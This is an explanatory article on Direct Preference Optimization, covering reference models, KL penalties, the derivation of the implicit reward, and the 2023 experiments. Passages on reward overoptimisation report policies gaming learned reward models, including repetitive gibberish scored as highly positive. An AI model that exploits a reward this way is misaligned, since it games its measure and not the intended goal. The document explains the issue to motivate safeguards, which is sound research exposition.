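# Direct Preference Optimization, its implicit reward, and the design of fine-tuning losses that stay near a reference model

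## What is a reference model, and why does fine-tuning need one?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the leading method for fitting a language model to human preferences. RLHF trains a second network, the reward model, to score answers as people would, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO doesn't use a reward model, but it keeps RLHF's reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model, usually taken just before preference training begins. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the model being trained differ from those of the frozen copy.

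The reference model came into preference training with RLHF, and the reasons for having one are easiest to see there.

### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

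$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. For a response of several hundred tokens, the product is tiny, so researchers work with natural logarithms, which turn it into a sum. For the three-token response, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41.

For any given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives probabilities to possible actions. The fine-tuning literature uses the same word for language models, with responses as the actions. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model.

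The plainest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Somebody collects prompts with good example responses, and training raises the probability of those responses by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The three-token response above has a loss of 2.41, most of which comes from the token with probability 0.2. (Many implementations divide the loss by the number of tokens.) In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out that the SFT gradient gives the log-probability of every token in the examples the same weight. Whoever picked the examples has already made all the judgments of quality, and the loss cannot use the information that one response is worse than another. Rafailov and colleagues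 note that people can often compare two responses more easily than an expert can write a good one.

### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a response $y_w$ that a labeller preferred and a response $y_l$ that they rejected. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the whole procedure to language models, first asked labellers to mark responses out of ten instead of comparing them. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and marks drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing model's output. The team switched to asking for the best of four responses, but the labels were still noisy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues themselves picked the same response only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

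A useful model of such data must let the better response win usually but not always. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

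With no gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the chance the same, so we can use comparisons to learn how far apart the responses to a prompt are, but not how good they are in absolute terms. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

The reward model is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. Developers usually build it from the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected response higher by 1. Developers train a reward model so that they can score responses no human has looked at, but this also causes the problems described below.

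### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

with the KL term, like the reward, averaged over the prompts in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The first term is the average score of responses that the policy itself generates. It pushes probability towards whatever the reward model rates highly. The second term charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and here it equals the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over the policy's own responses:

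$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for diverging. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made some response twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model. The log of 20 is about 3, so the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from that response's reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, and at $\beta = 0$ the objective doesn't depend on the reference model. The objective has a closed-form solution, which is where the derivation of DPO starts.

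$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model, but it does not fix how far the model diverges. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a target.

Their reference model was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which for some tasks they had first fine-tuned on books. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model in later practice is most often the product of supervised fine-tuning on instructions, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The recipe became well known through InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with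 Human Feedback*. Human judges preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version in the RLHF objective, which averages over the trained model's responses, is the reverse KL. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses. The gap between the two can be large even when a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B:

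| Reference model (A, B) | Trained model (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the trained model almost never produces B, a response that the reference model produced half the time. The reverse KL stays small because it averages over the trained model's outputs, which rarely include B. As the trained model's probability of B falls to zero, the reverse KL rises only to log 2, or about 0.69, while the forward KL grows without limit. In the second row, the trained model produces B half the time although the reference model almost never did, and the reverse KL is the larger of the two.

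A reverse-KL penalty therefore strongly discourages new behaviour but only weakly discourages the loss of existing behaviour. Wang and colleagues call it "zero-forcing" because it becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has none under the reference model. This makes it useful for preventing strange outputs, but it may not preserve everything the original model could do.

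SFT also minimises a KL divergence, but it uses the forward KL, and the distribution of the training examples takes the place of the reference model. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert traces the difference to where the samples come from, which is a fixed dataset in SFT and the policy itself in reinforcement learning. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the common textbook description of forward KL as "mass-covering" (it spreads the model over everything in the target) and reverse KL as "mode-seeking" (it settles on one peak) transfers badly to RLHF. The description holds when the model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence. How many good responses it still produces then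 depends mostly on $\beta$, the differences in reward and the reference probabilities.

### Why penalise movement at all?

Fine-tuning needs a reference model mainly because the reward model is unreliable far from its training data. Labellers typically compare responses sampled from the starting model, so the reward model learns to score responses like those accurately. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike those responses, and optimisation pushes it towards text that the reward model overrates.

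Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty while training a policy to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, with a classifier of Amazon reviews in place of human judges. All three continuations they print begin "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. When they added a bonus for randomness, the policy still produced gibberish, though it was slightly more varied. The penalty had kept the output close to ordinary English, which the reward did not measure.

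The failure is usually more gradual. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and later fell, while the score from the smaller model kept climbing. (In their runs the KL penalty did no better than stopping early; whether it earns its keep in practice is a separate matter.)

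How far can a policy safely go, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the number of comparisons, $M$, behind the reward model. For a policy with a KL budget of $K$, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further movement adds no true reward and may reduce it. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles this threshold, from about 7 to about 14. The proof drastically simplifies by assuming independent, normally distributed rewards, but the formula closely fitted the paper's experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). If the law holds generally, more preference data will not soon remove the need to limit movement.

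The other reason to use a reference model is to preserve variety in the policy's responses. A policy maximizes expected reward alone by always giving the top-scoring response, since adding a second good answer doesn't raise the average. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that, in experiments on planning tasks, output diversity kept declining when training had no KL term. With the term, the model kept some of its original variety but had lower training accuracy.

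A very small penalty is not enough, however. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally probable under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, the optimal policy makes the better response more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. A large penalty can hurt performance, by an amount that depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small model trained with $\beta = 0.3$ kept about its initial diversity on one task and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, the model trained with the same $\beta$ solved only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearses stored solutions. The penalty can preserve diversity only where the reference model already has it.

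Neither reason makes a reference penalty necessary in all reinforcement learning. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding but not in training on human preferences, there is no learned reward model to exploit, and Lambert lists several 2026 recipes that drop the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

### What the reinforcement-learning stage cost

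The RLHF objective is awkward to optimise because it averages over responses that the policy generates, and generating them means picking discrete tokens, a step that cannot be differentiated. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. As Wang and colleagues describe it, PPO needs four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts future reward to make the updates less noisy. It also needs fresh responses throughout training, because the policy has changed since it generated the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled responses to train a policy.

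Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs one model and a fixed dataset. Adding a reference model takes few extra computing resources because the responses are known in advance. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that one can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, which halves peak memory. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to optimise the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, on a fixed set of preference pairs, with computing requirements close to those of SFT.

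## How does DPO replace the reward model with a formula?

For any reward function, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy, so for any policy we can write down a reward function for which that policy is optimal. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward model's output. Fitting the preference data then trains the policy itself.

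We will use a small example throughout the derivation. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response, A, has the lowest reward. Let β be 1 for now.

### The best policy for a known reward

A policy identical to the reference model has an average reward of 0.7 and no KL penalty, so its score on the RLHF objective is 0.7. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, so its score is 0.39. The best policy lies between these two.

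To find it, note that the reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so we can put them under one average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, all three terms fit inside one logarithm:

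$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to 1. In the example they are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to 2.793. We can fix this by dividing each value by the sum, called the partition function $Z(x)$:

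$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy.

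| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

The optimal policy is the reference model with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e$, or about 2.72. This policy achieves an objective value of 1.03, compared with 0.7 for the unchanged reference model and 0.39 for always choosing C.

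With β = 0.5, each point of reward multiplies the relative probability by $e^2$, or 7.39, and the optimal probabilities become 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. Halving the penalty lets the policy put more probability on C. Response B has a higher reward than the reference model's average, yet it loses probability at both settings. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.03 in the first case and 1.31 in the second.

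This formula is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2007 paper on robot control. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior and the reward provides the evidence that updates it.

But the formula was hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) calls the optimal policy incomputable for this reason, except for rewards of a very specific form.

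### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids the sum. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The last term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is still unknown, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

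In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. They rise by exactly 1 from A to B and from B to C, as the true rewards do, but all three are too low by log Z, or 1.03. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios are −2.61, −0.61 and 1.39, and multiplying them by 0.5 gives implicit rewards of −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. These also rise by exactly 1 at each step, but are too low by 1.31. The two values of β give very different policies, but both policies encode the same differences in reward.

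Those differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. When we substitute the expression for the reward, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. To keep the next two formulas short, we can leave the prompt out of the probabilities:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

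This is the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another, written without a reward model and without the enormous sum. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place (θ stands for the network's adjustable weights). It then adjusts θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss is the average negative log-probability of those preferences:

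$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. The quantity inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Computing it requires only the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model, four numbers per pair. The same substitution works when labellers rank several responses, because $Z(x)$ also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

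We can check that this loss leads to the right policy. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The rewards of B and C differ by 1, so labellers choose C about 73% of the time. Over many comparisons between B and C, the average loss is 0.58 at a margin of 1. It rises to 0.86 at a margin of 3, because the 27% of comparisons that favour B then have a much larger loss. The minimum is at exactly 1, the true gap in reward. Comparisons between A and B determine the other gap in the same way. Given both gaps, only one set of probabilities sums to 1, and it is the optimal policy in the table.

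The loss has a minimum at a finite margin because the labellers disagree. If every comparison favoured C, a larger margin would always reduce the loss. This affects how well DPO keeps a model near its reference.

### Relative to the reference

The margin measures how the policy has changed from the reference model, so it can be positive even when the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, and training moves these to −118 and −113. The log-ratios are +2 and −3, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. But the rejected response is still about 150 times as probable as the preferred one under the policy.

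Why not compare the policy's own probabilities directly? The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives one reason: without the reference model, a preference loss could reward responses that were already likely before training. Some methods from the same period did use the policy's probabilities alone. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe one of them, SLiC-HF, whose loss penalises the policy until the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed amount. A separate term raises the probability of a good response. In SLiC-HF, developers choose the target gap, and it is the same for every pair. In DPO, the target follows from the preferences and the reference model. For the optimal policy,

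$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

For the pair above, the first term on the right is −10. If the true rewards differ by 0.5, the second term is 5 and the optimum is −5, the value the policy had reached in training. The preferred response would become more probable than the other only if the rewards differed by more than 1.

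Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods stop being equivalent in such cases, because the derivation tacitly assumes that the optimal policy favours the preferred response. It's hard to see where the algebra needs that assumption. With enough comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss on this pair also has its minimum at −5, so DPO and RLHF share an optimum that many developers would not want. The paper is more convincing when it warns that the DPO loss can fall while a model still favours the rejected response.

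### Theorem 1

The derivation started from a reward and found its optimal policy. DPO instead searches among policies, so if some reward functions had no policy to represent them, DPO could fit fewer patterns of preference than a reward model can.

Rafailov and colleagues answer this by grouping reward functions into equivalence classes. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

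$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

In the example, (0, 1, 2) and (5, 6, 7) are equivalent, but (0, 1, 3) belongs to another class because the gap between its last two rewards is different. Rafailov and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities, since $f(x)$ cancels in the difference, and that they have the same optimal policy. For example, adding 5 to every reward multiplies each term in the table's fourth column by $e^5$, and dividing by the sum cancels that factor. So comparisons can't show which of several equivalent rewards is the true one, but choosing any of them leads to the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective.

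Theorem 1 states that every equivalence class contains a reward function of the form

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for some policy π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. Language models normally meet the second condition, since the function that produces their token probabilities never outputs an exact zero.

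To prove this, let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for an arbitrary reward $r$. By the formula for the reward, $r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$ equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $\pi_r$ to the reference model, which is the required form. This new reward is equivalent to $r$ because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

There is also only one such reward in each class. Suppose that two policies, π and π′, gave equivalent rewards that differed by $f(x)$. Then for every response,

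$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the exponential factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0. In the example with β = 1, the one reward function that DPO can express is (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97). Statisticians who fit a Bradley–Terry model usually have to add a rule to fix the absolute level of the rewards, such as an average reward of zero. DPO doesn't need such a rule because the probabilities must sum to 1.

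That level means little on its own. If a second prompt had three responses with the same reference probabilities and rewards of 5, 6 and 7, their implicit rewards would also be −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The implicit reward ranks responses to the same prompt, but it does not show that the second prompt's worst response is better than the first prompt's best. An implicit reward of zero means only that training has not changed a response's probability.

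Theorem 1 also does not establish whether a particular network can represent the policy that it guarantees. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, stress that the derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, while a real model has far fewer adjustable weights than there are pairs of prompts and responses. DPO therefore finds the closest reward that the network can express, which depends on which responses people compared.

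Their counterexample has three equally probable responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The model has one adjustable parameter, and raising the middle response's probability relative to the worst lowers the best response's probability relative to the worst by the same factor. Nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst, so DPO fits them by raising the middle response's probability, which lowers the best one's. With β = 1, as the share of other comparisons approaches zero, the best response's probability drops from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Exact RLHF with the true reward could not lower the average reward this way, because leaving the model unchanged would score higher on its objective.

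The labels in this example are plentiful and faithful to the true rewards, so better labelling would not help. It is less clear how much this problem matters in practice. A model with billions of weights is far more flexible than one with a single weight, but training it on one response still changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues report that a modified loss, which adds variables to make up for the missing flexibility, consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

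### What one training step does

A network learns by following the gradient of its loss, the direction in which small changes to its weights alter the loss fastest. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

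where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so the minus sign at the front disappears in the update. The last bracket contains two directions. The first raises the log-probability of the preferred response, exactly as supervised fine-tuning on that response would, and the second lowers the log-probability of the rejected one.

The factor with σ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each pair counts. It depends on the margin. At the start, every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. If the policy ranks a pair wrongly, with a margin of −3, the weight is 0.95. If it ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of +3, the weight is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward gets wrong. (The paper's appendix prints the two responses in this weight in the wrong order, which would reverse the effect. The main text has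 them right.)

Because the reference model is frozen, its log-probabilities vanish from the bracket when we differentiate, and it appears only in the weight. It therefore affects training only by determining when a pair has moved far enough, and never pulls the policy back directly.

For example, 73% of the comparisons between B and C favour C, and 27% favour B. When the margin reaches 1, each pair that favours C has a weight of 0.27 and each pair that favours B has a weight of 0.73, so the pushes in the two directions are equal and the policy stops changing. If every pair had the same weight, every step would push towards C, and the probability of B relative to C would keep falling towards zero.

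Rafailov and colleagues tried almost exactly this. Their *unlikelihood* baseline raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with no weight that depends on the margin and therefore no reference model. On a summarisation task, it produced text such as "girl when when when when", with the last word repeated for many lines. They attribute the failure to lowering probabilities without limit. A logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss decreases as much when a rejected response's probability falls from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ as when it falls from 1 to $10^{-10}$, and nothing in the loss requires that probability to go to sensible text. The evidence is two printed samples, both clear failures, and the paper has no summarisation scores for this baseline.

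The coefficient β enters the gradient twice, once at the front and once inside the weight. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyzes the effect for a related loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and the same calculation applies to DPO. A larger β makes the first updates stronger, but it also makes the weight fall off sooner as the two log-ratios separate. With β = 1, the product of β and the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.00005 by the time the log-ratios differ by 10. With β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and is still 0.027 at the same point. A smaller β therefore makes the updates weaker at first but keeps them going much longer, and the policy ends up further from the reference model. This agrees with the role of β in the RLHF objective. To reach a margin of 1, the relative probability of two responses must change by a factor of 2.7 if β is 1 and by a factor of about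 22,000 if β is 0.1, the default in the original experiments.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task tested the derivation most directly, because the true reward was known. The model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier was used in place of a human judge. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs from each set of four.

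They then did 22 training runs with several methods and a range of settings, including four values of β for DPO, from 0.05 to 5. After every 100 training steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both measurements matter because a method can gain reward by drifting further from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO runs that used the classifier itself as the reward.

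By the derivation above, no policy can beat the exact solutions of the RLHF objective on this measure. PPO with the true reward didn't rely on a learned reward model, so it must have fallen short because it did not optimise the objective well. DPO came closer to the optimum on this small problem. The result doesn't show how well PPO could have done with more careful tuning, although Rafailov and colleagues did adjust its settings and normalise its rewards.

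The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and an existing set of human preferences. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone barely improved on the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned β, so DPO might have scored higher with more tuning.

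Since GPT-4 was the judge, they also recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. That lead is modest, since the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and somewhat more because two people often judged the same pair. When two people did judge the same pair, they agreed only 65% of the time.

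GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgments with it were generally closer to the human ones.

They also tested both summarisation models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. With a little randomness in the sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both models did much worse than on Reddit posts, but DPO still did better than PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts that DPO could not use because they had no preference labels.

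The third task, answering a single question from a user, gives the weakest comparison with RLHF. The data came from 170,000 dialogues released by the AI company Anthropic. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the untuned model from which their own training had started. As a substitute, they sampled 128 answers to each question from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this procedure, which requires a lot of computation. Among the methods that require little, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 favored over the dataset's preferred answers.

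Those answers were not always correct. For "what is 7 plus 2", the dataset's preferred answer was 11. The DPO model's response gave the correct answer, nine, followed by a rambling explanation of an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 rated the answer of 11 as better and described it as accurate.

The DPO paper was a runner-up for the main prize at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adoption took a few months because developers first had to discover that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first of many popular models to use it, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct followed. In later comparisons, reinforcement learning has generally performed slightly better. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*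 of the course on post-training, describes DPO as a way to get a good model but not the best one. Several open developers still used it in late 2025, including the makers of Olmo 3, who applied it to written-out reasoning after supervised fine-tuning.

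## How does the implicit reward compare with a trained reward model?

DPO trains a language model that can also be used to score responses. This score, the implicit reward, can replace a reward model's output, for instance in ranking new responses. In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would perform on unfamiliar data compared with learning from an explicit reward function. In later tests, the trained reward model mostly does better, though the implicit reward sometimes wins.

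### A score for change

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every response has an implicit reward of zero, whether it is a careful answer or a string of random letters. Training then makes these rewards differ, but they remain comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

The sign of the score doesn't show whether a response is good, either. If we average the implicit reward over the reference model's own responses, we get

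$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the two models differ. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the implicit rewards were −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and their average under the reference probabilities is −0.33. The original model's responses therefore end up with a negative score on average, however good that model was.

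### What a single token's score means

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each token has a share of the total, and it is tempting to read that share as a verdict on the token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what it means for an optimal policy. They treat writing as a series of decisions, where the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The token's share is then

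$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r$ is any reward given for the token itself, and $V$ is the value of unfinished text, a measure of the reward still to come. To compute $V$, we average exp(future reward/β) over the reference model's possible continuations, take the logarithm and multiply by β. Finished text has a value of zero.

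We can see this in the three-response example. Suppose A is one word, while B and C are two words each and begin with the same word. The reward (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) comes only at the end of the response.

| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Share of implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of B and C | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.50 |
| Second word of B | 0.6 | 0.356 | −0.52 |
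| Second word of C | 0.4 | 0.644 | 0.48 |

The shared first word has no reward of its own, but it gets 0.50 because it raises the value of the text from 1.03 to 1.52. B's second word gets −0.52 even though it completes a response with a reward of 1, because the policy could still have completed C, which has a reward of 2. A token's share measures how much the token changes the value of the text, which depends on what the reference model would have written next.

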